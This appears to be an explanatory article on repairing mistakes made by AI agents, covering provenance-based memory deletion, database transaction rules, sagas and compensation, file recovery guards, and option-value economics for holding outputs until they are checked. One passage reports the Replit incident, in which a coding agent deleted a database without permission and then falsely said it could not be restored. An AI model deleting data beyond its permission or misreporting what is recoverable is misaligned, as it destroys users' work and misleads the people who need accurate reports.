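The paper's provenance graph, which records such links, is part of a system named DeLLM. DeLLM stores every message and gives the model, along with each new message, at most five earlier ones close to it in meaning. It records an arrow from each of these messages, including the new one, to the model's reply. When the user asks DeLLM to delete a message, it follows the arrows and also deletes the message's whole influence set.

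The limit of five matters for deletion. Many chatbots always show the model the previous exchange, so every reply would depend on the one before it. Deleting an early message would mean deleting everything after it.

In one test, simulated users stated ten facts about themselves and later asked the system to delete one. Models using DeLLM then answered 2.5 percent of questions about the deleted fact correctly, close to the 1 to 1.7 percent for models that had never seen it. Models with an ordinary conversation memory, which had only been asked to remove the fact, still answered 96 and 98.5 percent correctly. With DeLLM, accuracy on the other facts stayed at 100 percent. In a smaller comparison, the researcher instead deleted every message similar in meaning to the request. This matched DeLLM's deletion rate only at a setting so broad that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8 percent.

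DeLLM doesn't record links between a user's own messages, so deleting "I live in Paris" could leave in place a message about running beside the Seine. The five messages it selects also sometimes leave out the one the model needs. On a set of long conversations between people, one model answered 79 percent of questions correctly with DeLLM and 84 percent with the full history. When removing one bad source would mean discarding a whole summary, the paper suggests writing a new summary from the remaining sources.

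### Withdraw, rebuild, validate, republish

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, apply this idea to everything an agent stores. Their system, MemoRepair, works in four stages:

1. **Withdraw.** The software follows the provenance graph from the bad item and takes everything in its influence set out of use before it repairs anything.
2. **Rebuild.** It recalculates cached results, rewrites summaries and procedures from sources that are still valid, and adjusts skills that exist as model weights. Items without enough valid support stay withdrawn.
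3. **Validate.** It tests each rebuilt item, for example by running a procedure in an isolated environment.
4. **Republish.** An item goes back into use only if it passes, and only if every rebuilt item it depends on has passed too.

Withdrawing first roughly doubles the repair time. Without it, the agent could go on using every affected item until the repair was finished.

Rebuilding everything can take a lot of resources, so the software selects which items to rebuild. It gives each item a value w and a cost c, and picks the set with the largest total of w − λc, where λ sets how heavily cost counts. A set that includes an item must also include any other rebuilt items it needs. Suppose λ is 1, the purchasing template has a value of 5 and a cost of 2, and the weekly summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 3. The summary isn't worth rebuilding alone, because 1 − 3 = −2. But the template needs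 the summary, and the two together total 3 − 2 = 1, so the software rebuilds both. Zhao and colleagues prove that a standard graph algorithm finds the best set exactly.

The evaluation of MemoRepair used two benchmarks, one with records of tool use and one with long tasks that rely on memory. In each, source items were deleted or corrected, or the tools behind them were changed. Six existing memory systems, including mem0, left between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of the affected items in use, and at least 92.4 percent of the agents' later action records drew on outdated information. With MemoRepair, both figures were zero.

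MemoRepair recovered 91.1 to 94.3 percent of the items that a full rebuild would have recovered, at 57 to 76 percent of the cost. But even a full rebuild recovered only a minority of the items that the software had marked for rebuilding. MemoRepair recovered between 5.1 percent of the marked items (after deletions in the memory benchmark) and 45.1 percent (after corrections in the tool benchmark). Fixing the purchasing note would count as a correction, the most favorable case in both benchmarks, but the manufacturer might still lose more than half of what depended on the note.

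Skills stored as model weights need separate treatment. Zhao and colleagues measured how well the model suppressed deleted information that had shaped such a skill. Repairing only the stored items around the skill raised the score from 8.7 to just 12.5 percent, but adjusting the weights as well raised it to 86.4 percent.

### Repairs that do not last

An operator can save more work by replaying only the steps that seem to matter. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested a method that starts from a memory someone has identified as wrong. It traces what depends on that memory, leaves alone anything that also has independent support, and reruns the affected steps that could influence the final answer. Like replay, it repairs only what the agent stores and cannot undo outside effects.

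The method corrected the agent's answer in 85.3 percent of 150 cases with planted errors. But in 26.6 percent of the corrected cases, the answer was wrong again when the researchers repeated the request in a fresh session with the repaired memory. Rerunning nearly all the steps reduced this to 7.1 percent, but took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7. Most of the errors that returned were outdated records that the agent had failed to update or delete. A correct answer right after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, and an operator would learn more by starting a new session and asking again.

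The check for independent support could also leave the purchasing error in place. One unaffected source is enough to protect an item, even if that source supports only part of it. The weekly summary draws on correct notes about other suppliers, so it would probably stay in use with the wrong payment terms. In the experiment, removing the check hardly changed how often errors returned (26.5 percent), so few test cases can have depended on it.

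### The price of complete provenance

MemoRepair achieves zero exposure by withdrawing everything that the provenance graph links to the bad item, so nothing affected can remain in use if the graph is complete. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1 percent of the graph's arrows at random, 17.7 percent of the affected items stayed in use. When 5 percent were missing, 61.8 percent did. Losing a single arrow can leave many items undetected because it may be the only route to them. If the purchasing agent failed to record that the summary came from the note, the operator would miss all eight members of the note's influence set.

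The operator might not notice the gap either. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, the completeness of a rollback refers only to discovered dependents. The manufacturer could truthfully report that it had repaired every known dependent of the note even if it knew of none.

The sound rule from *Forget the Lineage* counts everything the model had in view as an input. This avoids such gaps as long as the software has access to the model's whole prompt, but it produces large influence sets, so far more has to be withdrawn. The researchers applied the rule to mem0, which shows the model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory. In a run with 60 messages, deleting the messages that contained secrets left only 3 of 130 memories.

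Rebuilding can make up for much of this loss. On ten long conversations, deleting a random 1 percent of turns cut the agent's score on questions it should still have been able to answer from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100. A model then took 19 minutes to rewrite the memories of the 169 affected sessions from the remaining turns, and the score returned to 27.9. When the model had written its memories from four turns at a time, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7, and rewriting 57 short passages restored it.

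*Forget the Lineage* also describes a way to avoid searching for dependent memories later. Its system, LinEra, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of its inputs. Destroying the original memory's key makes every memory derived from it unreadable at once, including copies in backups. The researchers deleted the 35 planted secrets, then acted as an attacker with all the files and the current keys. They could recover at least some information about 22 of the secrets when each memory had an independent key, and about none with LinEra. This protects the deleted information from later theft, but the agent still needs replacements for the memories it has lost.

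LinEra, MemoRepair and DeLLM work only if someone recorded the inputs to each item when the agent wrote it. Ding and colleagues warn that summarizing often destroys this record. If the purchasing agent merged four weekly summaries into a monthly one and kept no list of sources, nobody could trace the note's influence on anything the agent later wrote from the monthly summary. The operator could prevent this by saving a list of sources with every summary. Having the agent summarize one supplier at a time could also keep the influence sets small.

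## Effects outside the system and work built on a mistake

With complete provenance, the manufacturer could find and rebuild everything the agent stored because of the wrong note. It still couldn't recall the six orders, and it would have to decide what to do with changes that coworkers made to the template while it contained the error. Database designers faced both problems decades ago, because programs that share a database constantly use each other's results and any of them can fail halfway. Much of their solution is rules for when one program may rely on another's output.

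### Using a result before it is final

A transaction is a program run that the database treats as a unit, such as a transfer between two bank accounts. If the transaction commits, the database makes its changes permanent and will not cancel them. If it aborts, the database removes all its effects.

An aborted transaction's effects are easy to remove as long as nothing has used them. Suppose x and y both hold 1. Transaction T1 changes x to 2. T2 reads the 2 before T1 commits, which is called a dirty read, and changes y to 3 because of it. Then T1 aborts. Setting x back to 1 isn't enough, because T2 worked out y's new value from the cancelled value of x. The database also has to abort T2, then any transaction that read y from T2, and so on, in what is called a cascading abort.

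If T2 has already committed, the database must either keep a result that rests on a cancelled value or break its guarantee by cancelling T2. A rule from database theory prevents this by requiring that a transaction not commit until every transaction it read from has committed. Executions that follow this rule are called "recoverable". Cancellations can still cascade, but never to a committed transaction.

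Cascades waste work, and the database has to track which transaction read from which, so many databases are stricter. The options differ in what T2 has to wait for while T1 is unfinished:

- In a recoverable execution, T2 may read x but must wait to commit.
- In a cascadeless execution, T2 must wait to read x.
- In a strict execution, T2 must wait to read x or to overwrite it.

The ban on overwriting exists because databases often undo a change by restoring the previous value. For example, x starts at 1, T1 changes it to 2, and T2 then changes it to 3. If T1 aborts, restoring x to 1 erases T2's change.

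Under the recoverable version, the purchasing agent could write the summary, the template and six draft orders immediately, but it couldn't send any order until someone had confirmed the note. If the note turned out to be wrong, the software would discard all eight items. Under the cascadeless version, the weekly summary would leave out this supplier until someone had confirmed its terms. The strict version would also prevent a colleague from correcting the delivery address in the template until someone had approved the agent's draft, and few offices would accept that for long.

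None of this would have helped if the software had used the ordinary database meaning of "commit". A database commits a transaction when the program finishes normally, whatever it wrote. The agent saved its note without any technical failure, so the note would have been final within a fraction of a second, and every later read of it would have counted as clean. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) instead treats an agent's whole task as a transaction that commits only if the result meets the task's conditions and does not break certain rules about content. Otherwise, the software rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them. The manufacturer could require, for example, that stored payment terms match the supplier's contract. But somebody has to think of that condition in advance, and an error that no condition covers would still commit immediately.

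The database rules also assume that transactions influence each other only through the database. If a program shows a provisional figure on a screen and an employee types something based on it into another program, the database has no record of the connection. The database can hold back all output until the transaction commits, but not when the program needs to ask the user something halfway through. Agents often ask such questions, and a purchasing agent that asks which account to use for the advance payment has already passed its mistake on to a person.

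### Separate systems and the outside world

Agents often run on separate machines, exchange messages and save their states on their own schedules. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002), in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, describe a problem that can arise when a program in such a system fails and returns to a saved state, or checkpoint. If the program sent a message after that checkpoint, the receiver still has the message, but the sender's restored state has no record of sending it. To make the two consistent again, the receiver has to return to a checkpoint from before the message arrived.

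Suppose the manufacturer also uses a finance agent, and both agents start on Monday from saved states.

- On Tuesday, the finance agent sends the purchasing agent a budget.
- On Wednesday, the purchasing agent saves its state.
- On Thursday, the purchasing agent sends the finance agent a payment forecast.
- On Friday, the finance agent saves its state.

On Saturday the purchasing agent fails and returns to Wednesday, before it sent the forecast. The finance agent's Friday checkpoint includes the forecast, so the finance agent has to return to Monday, before it sent the budget. But the purchasing agent's Wednesday checkpoint includes the budget, so the purchasing agent has to return to Monday too. This is called the domino effect: after one failure, both agents lose the whole week's work, even though each had saved its state along the way.

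Elnozahy and colleagues describe two main ways to prevent it. The programs can coordinate their checkpoints, so that both agents save on Wednesday evening and can restart together from there. Or the software can log every message and every other unpredictable event. After a crash, a program then reruns from its checkpoint using the logged events until it reaches the state it was in before the crash. It sends the same messages again along the way, so the receivers don't have to go back.

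Logging works for crashes, which are the survey's subject, but it doesn't remove mistakes. The operator wants the purchasing agent to produce the same forecast again after a crash, but a different one after a misread email, when the finance agent has already used the wrong forecast. Replay with a corrected input would repair the purchasing agent but not the finance agent. Coordinated checkpoints are more useful here because they let the manufacturer return all its agents to a consistent earlier state, though it would lose everything they had done since.

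Neither method works outside the company's own systems. Elnozahy and colleagues cite a printer, which can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which can't recover money it has paid out. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it therefore has to make sure it can restore the state that produced the output, whatever fails afterwards. This is called the output commit problem. The usual solution is to save or log enough information before sending, which delays the output and can slow the system down. The system should also save each incoming message before using it, since the sender may not be able to repeat it.

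Suppose the purchasing agent sends its fourth order and crashes before recording it. It restarts from that morning's checkpoint, finds no record of the order and sends it again, so the supplier receives two. Ding and colleagues list such duplicates among the typical failures of agents that repeat outside actions after a restart. They also list the return of permissions that the agent had already used up, which could let an approval for one payment cover a second.

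Saving the state first prevents the duplicate, but it doesn't make the order correct. It only guarantees that the manufacturer will know what it sent and on what basis. The manufacturer needs to know this to correct the order, because compensation is the only remaining option for a commitment made outside the system.

### What makes a compensation sound

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a systematic form of compensation, the saga, in 1987. As Colombo and Pace recount, long jobs were a problem for databases, because locking the data until a job finished kept everyone else waiting, and a job that committed in stages couldn't roll back completed stages. A saga divides the job into short transactions T1, T2, …, Tn that commit one by one, and pairs each with a compensating transaction C1, C2, …, Cn. If T4 fails, the system runs C3, C2 and C1 in that order.

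A compensation often involves more than reversing a step. In Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, the shop takes the books out of stock, packs them while charging the customer, and then arranges a courier. If it can't get a courier, it refunds the customer and unpacks the books, then adds them back to the stock count and emails the customer. The shop unpacks the books before restocking them so that it doesn't count them as available while they are still in a parcel. If a compensation fails, the system notifies a person.

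Sagas deal with failures that occur during the job. The software stores a compensation when each step succeeds and normally discards all of them when the whole job succeeds. Each of the purchasing agent's six orders counted as a success, so when the employee found the note weeks later, the software would already have discarded its instructions for cancelling them. Colombo and Pace mention a few formal models that keep compensations after a job has finished. An agent that acts on its own stored outputs would need something similar, since its errors may be discovered long after the task is complete.

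By then, other work may depend on the original transaction. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz addressed this in 1990 with a condition that Colombo and Pace summarize. A compensation is sound if the transactions that depend on T have the same outcome whether T ran and the system compensated for it or T never ran at all. If a is the original transaction, b the dependent ones and r the compensation, this is the earlier equation for counterfactual equivalence:

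r(b(a(s))) = b(s)

So a compensation can achieve more than its name suggests, provided that the later work has the right form. It is enough if r cancels a when nothing comes between them, and if r and b give the same result in either order. Then

r(b(a(s))) = b(r(a(s))) = b(s)

Suppose a warehouse has 100 parts and an agent adds 50 to the count by mistake, making it 150. A colleague then removes 30 parts, which lowers the count to 120. Subtracting the mistaken 50 gives 70, the correct count. Restoring the saved count of 100 would erase the record of the 30 parts removed.

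Now suppose the later step is a rule that cancels a pending reorder when the count exceeds 120. The recorded count is 150, so the rule cancels the reorder. Subtracting 50 corrects the count but does not restore the reorder, which would have gone ahead at the correct count of 100. The compensation is the same as in the first case, but it fails here because the wrong count determined whether the reorder went ahead.

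The purchasing agent's mistake was followed by both types of later work. The colleague would have corrected the delivery address whatever the payment terms were, so that work remains right after the terms are corrected. But the agent also put the wrong terms into the orders, and correcting the note can't make those orders what they would have been with the right terms.

Colombo and Pace point out that formal proofs of this kind assume that every compensation succeeds, and often that each one is a perfect inverse, though perfect inverses are rare in practice. Whether an inverse counts as perfect also depends on the level of detail considered. Deleting an entry from a database index perfectly compensates for inserting it if only the list of entries matters, though the stored bits will probably differ from the original ones.

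### Sagas in agent systems

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with bookings for two flights, two hotels and a train. Each booking has a matching cancellation, subject to the provider's fees and rules. The system keeps a graph of which operations depend on which, and under what conditions. When an operation fails, the system uses the graph to work out what to cancel, then the agents replan the affected part of the trip.

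The system stores booking references, cancellation deadlines and the reasons for each decision outside the model, because models lose track of details in long conversations and the agent that made a booking may no longer be available. Separate agents with short contexts check the results, so the system can catch a booking that went through but was wrong. A serious failure in these checks also triggers compensation.

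Chang and Geng's experiments use planning problems rather than real bookings. In one, a relative's flight to a Thanksgiving dinner arrives three hours late. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, responded with a plan that left the oven unattended and allowed 30 minutes for a drive that takes an hour. Such tests show whether a system keeps to its constraints when it replans, but give little indication of whether a hotel or a parts supplier would accept a cancellation.

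According to *POLAR*, STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses them, and a single measure of severity determines whether a group of actions commits or aborts. POLAR scores an action higher if it has an exact inverse than if it can only be compensated for at a loss, such as a cancellation fee. It scores a whole sequence by its lowest-scoring step.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with waiting. The software lets an agent carry out reversible actions at once and compensates for them if the transaction aborts. It holds back irreversible actions, such as sending emails, until the transaction commits. In the meantime, the agent sees that the email is queued. The software also applies a version of the recoverability rule. A transaction can't commit until earlier ones that use the same resources have finished,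 and it aborts if something it read has since changed.

The researchers tested this on messages that the agent should not send. The agent's task failed in one of five ways, such as a tool error, a timeout or a veto, and the researchers counted how often the message went out anyway. They tested each method on 500 such cases.

| Method | Messages sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
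| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Restart from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the message wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Sagas did badly because they act only after a message has gone out and can't unsend it. Restarting from a checkpoint sent messages again, as with the purchasing agent's duplicate order. Two older methods that also hold messages back matched Atomix's score of zero, but needed more custom code for each tool. Every method delivered all 500 messages in a separate set that the agent was supposed to send, so the good results didn't come from blocking everything.

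The purchasing orders would probably still have passed through Atomix. In the experiment, a fault that the software could detect occurred before the transaction committed. Mohammadi and colleagues leave it to the operator to add a check that the content is correct. They also name a limit that applies to any software of this type. If a transaction includes two irreversible messages, such as an order to a supplier and an instruction to a bank, the software has to send one first, and it can't take that message back if the second fails permanently.

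Reversible actions can also have effects outside the system. A hotel sees a reservation as soon as the agent makes it, and may turn away another guest before the cancellation arrives. In database terms, the hotel has made a dirty read, and the agent's software can't undo the hotel's decision.

Compensation also requires permission at the time of the repair. Ding and colleagues found no work that measured whether agents can roll back the outside effects of their tools after their authority has lapsed. If the purchasing agent's access to the supplier's ordering system had expired, it couldn't revoke even the sixth order, and someone else would have to revoke it before the supplier accepted it.

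### Removing the mistake and keeping later work

Files and databases inside the company are easier to restore than orders, but Waghmare and Sufi found that common recovery methods go wrong once other people have made changes. Their file experiment tested the saved copy, the three-way merge, and a more cautious method that restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file after the agent's edit. Each result below was the same for all four versions of the file.

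| Later change by another writer | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mistake removed | Mistake removed | Mistake removed |
| In a different paragraph | Mistake removed, later work lost | Mistake remains, later work kept | Mistake removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Mistake removed, later work lost | Mistake remains, later work kept | Mistake remains, later work kept |

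Restoring the saved copy removes the mistake in every case, but it is the worst method for preserving the other writer's work. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery has to pass a separate test for each.

The second test is easy to overlook. When deleting the agent's table also erased a row someone had added later, an automatic comparison with the backup would have shown a perfect recovery. A simple guard that first checked for later changes blocked the deletion and preserved the row.

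The researchers tried a more selective repair for changes to individual values in SQLite, a small database system. They restored the old value only if the current value was still the one the agent had written. This worked when nobody else had changed the database and when someone had changed a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the repair left the newer value alone. The manufacturer could correct a supplier record this way, with a command that changes the payment terms to 30 days only if they are still "in advance".

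A guard also helped in Git, where the undo command alone had removed a colleague's later commit instead of the agent's. The guard stopped the command because the agent's commit was no longer the latest, so the colleague's commit was preserved. In these cases the guard only prevented damage, and a person still had to remove the agent's change.

The Git and SQLite tests covered 16 situations with two sets of text each, and a complete repeat gave the same outcomes. The later changes were always made before the recovery started. The tests didn't cover a colleague saving the file during the recovery. If that happened just after a guard had checked the file, the guard could miss the change.

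A three-way merge passed both tests when the edits were in different paragraphs, but it compares text, not meaning. Suppose a colleague had added a sentence elsewhere in the order template asking for a 2 percent discount in return for advance payment. Because the merge treats edits in different places as independent, it would remove the agent's payment clause but keep the colleague's sentence, which would no longer make sense. A cascading abort treats everything that read the mistake as dependent on it, so it would discard the corrected delivery address along with the discount. The manufacturer can use a provenance graph to find which later changes had the wrong clause as an input, and a person can then check those changes.

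Edits to the same line need a person because the file lacks information that software would need to resolve them. If the colleague changed "payment in advance" to "payment in advance, less 2 percent", the file doesn't show what the colleague would have written had the line said 30 days. The colleague may remember, so the easiest way to find out is probably to ask, preferably soon.

### Wrong beliefs about what is recoverable

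All these methods depend on the operator knowing which recovery options exist. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneur community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a database without permission and told him that it couldn't be restored. A Replit spokesperson later told IT Brew, for its article *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that the agent had hallucinated this answer and that the company's checkpoints had reversed the deletion. Replit then changed the agent so that it searches the company's documentation before answering such questions.

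The agent's false statement about recovery could have made the loss worse if the user had believed it. A user who thinks a database is gone may start rebuilding it by hand, and restoring the checkpoint would then erase the new entries. The false statement alone would have turned a deletion that was simple to reverse on the first day into one that needed a merge a week later.

People can also overestimate what they can undo. The data security company Rubrik sells a "rewind" function that restores files, databases, configurations and code to earlier snapshots after an agent has changed them. A Rubrik executive warned IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions beyond a company's control are harder to reverse. Someone who rewinds the purchasing agent's files might easily assume that doing so also cancels the orders.

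Even a documented undo command may not fully restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi started from a draft list that described a Git commit as restorable and named the command for undoing it. When they ran that command during an unfinished merge of two lines of work, it restored the files but not Git's record of the merge. The SQLite tool they tested made each change permanent before returning a result, so sending the standard rollback command afterwards undid nothing.

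Operators therefore need a better source than the agent's own account. A technology risk specialist at PwC suggested to IT Brew that companies use ordinary scripts for critical changes, because a script can save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact reverse operation. Lemkin could have used such a file to answer his question without relying on the agent. Like any saved copy, though, the file would not account for changes made after it was written. A company can find out how serious this problem is by trying the recovery on a copy of its data after a few employees have added work to it.

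## The value of keeping a choice open until more is known

The recovery problems described so far start when something uses a mistaken output. An operator could avoid most of them by holding each output until someone has checked it. But this also delays the correct outputs, usually the great majority, so the operator needs a way to decide when a hold is worth the delay. Economists developed one in the 1970s for deciding whether to build on wild land.

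### An idea from nature conservation

Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir now, or leave it alone and decide again in ten years. Cost–benefit analysts used to replace each uncertain benefit with its average and recommend building if the total came out positive. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in an article of the same year, showed that this method favors building too strongly. Researchers may later learn more about what the valley is worth, and the government can use their findings only if it hasn't already built. Averages calculated today leave out the value of being able to use those findings, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

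Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, counts himself among the analysts who had relied on averages. He also explains that "quasi" was added because economists already used "option value" for a premium that comes from people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on that dislike, so even a government that cares only about average results should take it into account.

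According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on environmental cost–benefit analysis, keeping a choice open until more is known has value only under three conditions: the step is irreversible, its results are uncertain, and there is a chance to learn more before taking it. The purchasing agent's first order met all three. The manufacturer couldn't recall the order once the supplier had accepted it, the payment terms might have been wrong, and an employee could have looked them up in the contract.

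Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated the value of waiting to learn more in a partly invented case. Botanists had found a perennial wild relative of corn in a remote mountain region of Mexico, and it might one day save farmers from replanting. Fisher and Hanemann imagined that someone had to decide, before the discovery, whether to develop the region. They put the expected future benefit of development at $3.111 billion and that of preservation at $0.763 billion. Even so, the chance to find out first what grew there was worth $0.328 billion. Developers should therefore have started at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. An analyst who considered only these expected benefits would have approved the project for any positive difference.

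### Waiting with and without learning

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains the idea with a two-period model. Someone can carry out a project in the first period or wait and decide in the second, but nobody can undo the project. An uncertain fact θ, such as the value of the valley, becomes known between the two periods.

In slightly simplified notation, let A be the average value of acting now, and let u be the payoff during the first period from waiting. In the second period, acting yields g(θ) and not acting yields n(θ). E stands for the average over everything θ could turn out to be. The value of waiting then depends on what the decision-maker can do in the second period:

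- If they learn θ and then choose, waiting is worth W_L = u + E[max{g(θ), n(θ)}].
- If they can still act but have learned nothing, it is worth W_B = u + max{E[g(θ)], E[n(θ)]}.
- If the choice is now or never, it is worth N = u + E[n(θ)].

W_L and W_B differ only in the order of E and max. Someone who learns θ can pick the better action in each case, while someone who learns nothing has to pick one action for all cases. W_L is never smaller than W_B, because someone who learns θ can always ignore it.

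Three differences between these values matter for the decision:

- Net present value: NPV = A − N
- Quasi-option value: QOV = W_L − W_B
- Simple option value: SOV = W_B − N

Net present value, the figure in an ordinary cost–benefit analysis, compares acting now with never acting. Quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that the decision-maker waits. Simple option value is the gain from still being able to act later, even without new information.

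Acting now is better than waiting if A > W_L. Subtracting N from both sides gives A − N > (W_L − W_B) + (W_B − N), or

NPV > QOV + SOV

Anyone who acts whenever NPV is positive will therefore sometimes act too early.

In both of Traeger's numerical examples, a project costs 1 and is equally likely to pay a high amount or nothing. If the decision-maker waits, the cost and the payoff come one period later, and a discount factor β converts them to today's values. With β = 0.9, a payment of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today.

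Suppose the high payoff is 2. The average payoff is 1, the same as the cost, so NPV is 0. Acting later without new information would also break even, so SOV is 0. With learning, the decision-maker acts only if the payoff is high, and then gains 2 − 1 = 1, worth β today. This happens half the time, so QOV is β/2 and waiting is better. If the high payoff falls to 1.5, NPV drops to −1/4, and a decision-maker using an ordinary analysis would reject the project for good. But QOV is β/4, because the project would still be worth carrying out if the payoff turned out to be high.

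Now suppose the high payoff is 4. NPV is −1 + 2 = 1. Acting one period later without new information has the same average value, discounted by β, so SOV is β. With learning, the decision-maker gains 3 half the time, so W_L is 1.5β, and QOV is 1.5β − β = 0.5β. Waiting is better if 1.5β > 1, or β > 2/3. If β is below 2/3, the loss from delay is greater than the value of the information.

| | High payoff 2, β = 0.9 | High payoff 4, β = 0.9 | High payoff 4, β = 0.5 |
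|---|---|---|---|
| NPV | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple option value | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Quasi-option value | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Their sum | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| Better choice | Wait | Wait | Act now |

In the middle column, waiting is better than acting immediately, even though QOV is less than half of NPV. Waiting delays the project's value of 1, which reduces that value by 0.1 but makes information worth 0.45 available. Comparing only QOV and NPV would favor acting immediately, because it treats the project's value as forfeited by waiting.

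### Related measures

In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck measured the value of waiting differently. They compared the right to invest now or later with the right to invest now or never:

DPOV = max{A, W_L} − max{A, N}

Waiting is better if the Dixit–Pindyck option value is positive. If it is zero, acting now is better when the project's net present value (NPV) is positive, and dropping the project is better when its NPV is negative.

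When the high payoff is 2, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 0.45, the same as QOV. The two are equal whenever NPV is zero or negative and SOV is zero, because all the value of waiting comes from learning in that case. When the high payoff is 4 and β is 0.9, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35, less than the QOV of 0.45, because it counts only the improvement over investing at once. If β is 0.5 instead, the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, while QOV is 0.25.

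Fisher argued in a 1997 paper that the two measures were equivalent. Traeger reports that Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they differ. Fisher's subtraction works if waiting is the better choice both with and without learning. It fails in the middle column of the table, because someone who expected to learn nothing would act now. Usage still varies, and the OECD chapter applies "quasi-option value" to something closer to Dixit and Pindyck's measure.

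The distinction has practical consequences for anyone paying for information. The value of information in the whole decision is what the decision-maker gains by being able to learn, provided that they make the best choice in either situation:

VOI = max{A, W_L} − max{A, W_B}

Fisher and Hanemann spell out that quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) describes quasi-option value as "bounded by" the value of information, which refers to this lower bound but is easy to misread as an upper bound.

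QOV can exceed the value of information because it assumes the decision-maker waits in any case. If waiting is best even without learning, the two are equal. If acting now would be better without learning, the information adds less, because it has to improve on the value of acting now (A), which is higher than the value of waiting without learning (W_B). With a high payoff of 4 and β at 0.5, QOV is 0.25 but the value of information is zero, since the decision-maker will act before the information arrives. An operator who used QOV to set the budget for checking an agent's outputs could therefore spend too much on outputs that should go out immediately.

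A related confusion led the economist A. Myrick Freeman to conclude in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had calculated the net benefit of waiting, W_L − A. That can be negative, as in the last column of the table (0.75 − 1 = −0.25), but QOV cannot. They describe QOV as a hidden tax that someone who overlooks later information should add to the cost of acting. With a high payoff of 4 and β at 0.9, such a person would value acting at 1 and waiting at 0.9, and so would act. A tax of 0.45 lowers the value of acting to 0.55, so they would wait. With β at 0.5, acting is worth 0.75 after the tax and waiting is worth 0.5, so they would rightly act. Fisher and Hanemann also stress that Arrow and Fisher meant only to correct the calculation, never to rule out irreversible actions.

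### How much better than break-even

A two-period example is enough to explain the idea, but many investors can wait as long as they like while a project's value keeps changing. In their book, Dixit and Pindyck work out how high that value must rise before investing is better than waiting.

Let V be the current value of the project, I its cost, and V* the value at which to invest. An investor who is neutral to risk can borrow and lend at the interest rate ρ. The completed project pays out a share δ of its value each year, which the investor misses while waiting. The value also fluctuates randomly, with a volatility of σ a year. Under these assumptions, the option to invest is worth C·V^m, where C is a constant and m is the solution greater than 1 of

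½σ²m(m − 1) + (ρ − δ)m − ρ = 0

Two conditions determine the threshold. At V*, investing and keeping the option must be worth the same, so C·V*^m = V* − I. The two values must also rise at the same rate there, since otherwise investing slightly earlier or later would be better. This requires m·C·V*^(m − 1) = 1, so the option is worth V*/m at the threshold. Setting V*/m equal to V* − I gives

V* = I · m/(m − 1)

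Suppose the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent and the volatility is 20 percent. The equation for m becomes 0.02m(m − 1) = 0.04, so m is 2 and V* is 2I. The investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost, whereas under the ordinary rule the investor would proceed as soon as its value exceeded its cost.

More uncertainty raises the threshold for investing, from about 1.4 times the project's cost at 10 percent volatility to about 3.7 times at 40 percent. A higher cost of waiting lowers it. At 20 percent volatility, if the project pays out 8 percent a year instead of 4, the investor should act when its value reaches about 1.4 times its cost.

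This shouldn't become a rule that the expected benefit of an agent's output must be twice the possible loss. In the investment model, the project's value changes continuously, so new information arrives without anyone looking for it. The purchasing note doesn't become more or less correct from day to day. The manufacturer learns whether it is correct only if someone checks or evidence turns up, and after one good check there may be nothing more to learn by waiting.

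### The bad news principle

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, studied the same problem to explain why business investment sometimes collapses. He derived the rule that, in each period, an investor should go ahead only if waiting another period would cost more than the expected loss from investing now. That loss is the probability that the next news shows the investment was a mistake, multiplied by the amount the investor would then expect to pay to get the lost choice back.

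Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why good news doesn't appear in this rule, and traces the name to the 1983 version of Bernanke's paper. Compare a firm that builds a factory today with one that waits until profits rise. If profits rise, both firms end up with a factory and earn the same from then on, so those earnings don't affect which plan is better. The plans differ only before profits rise. The firm that built early earns the low profits in the meantime, while the firm that waited puts off the cost of building, and avoids it altogether if profits never rise.

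Maoz concludes that if a government caps only profits above the level at which firms would enter a market, the cap makes the investment less valuable but doesn't change when a firm should make it. He also shows that the condition on equal rates of increase, used above to find V*, expresses the same principle in continuous time.

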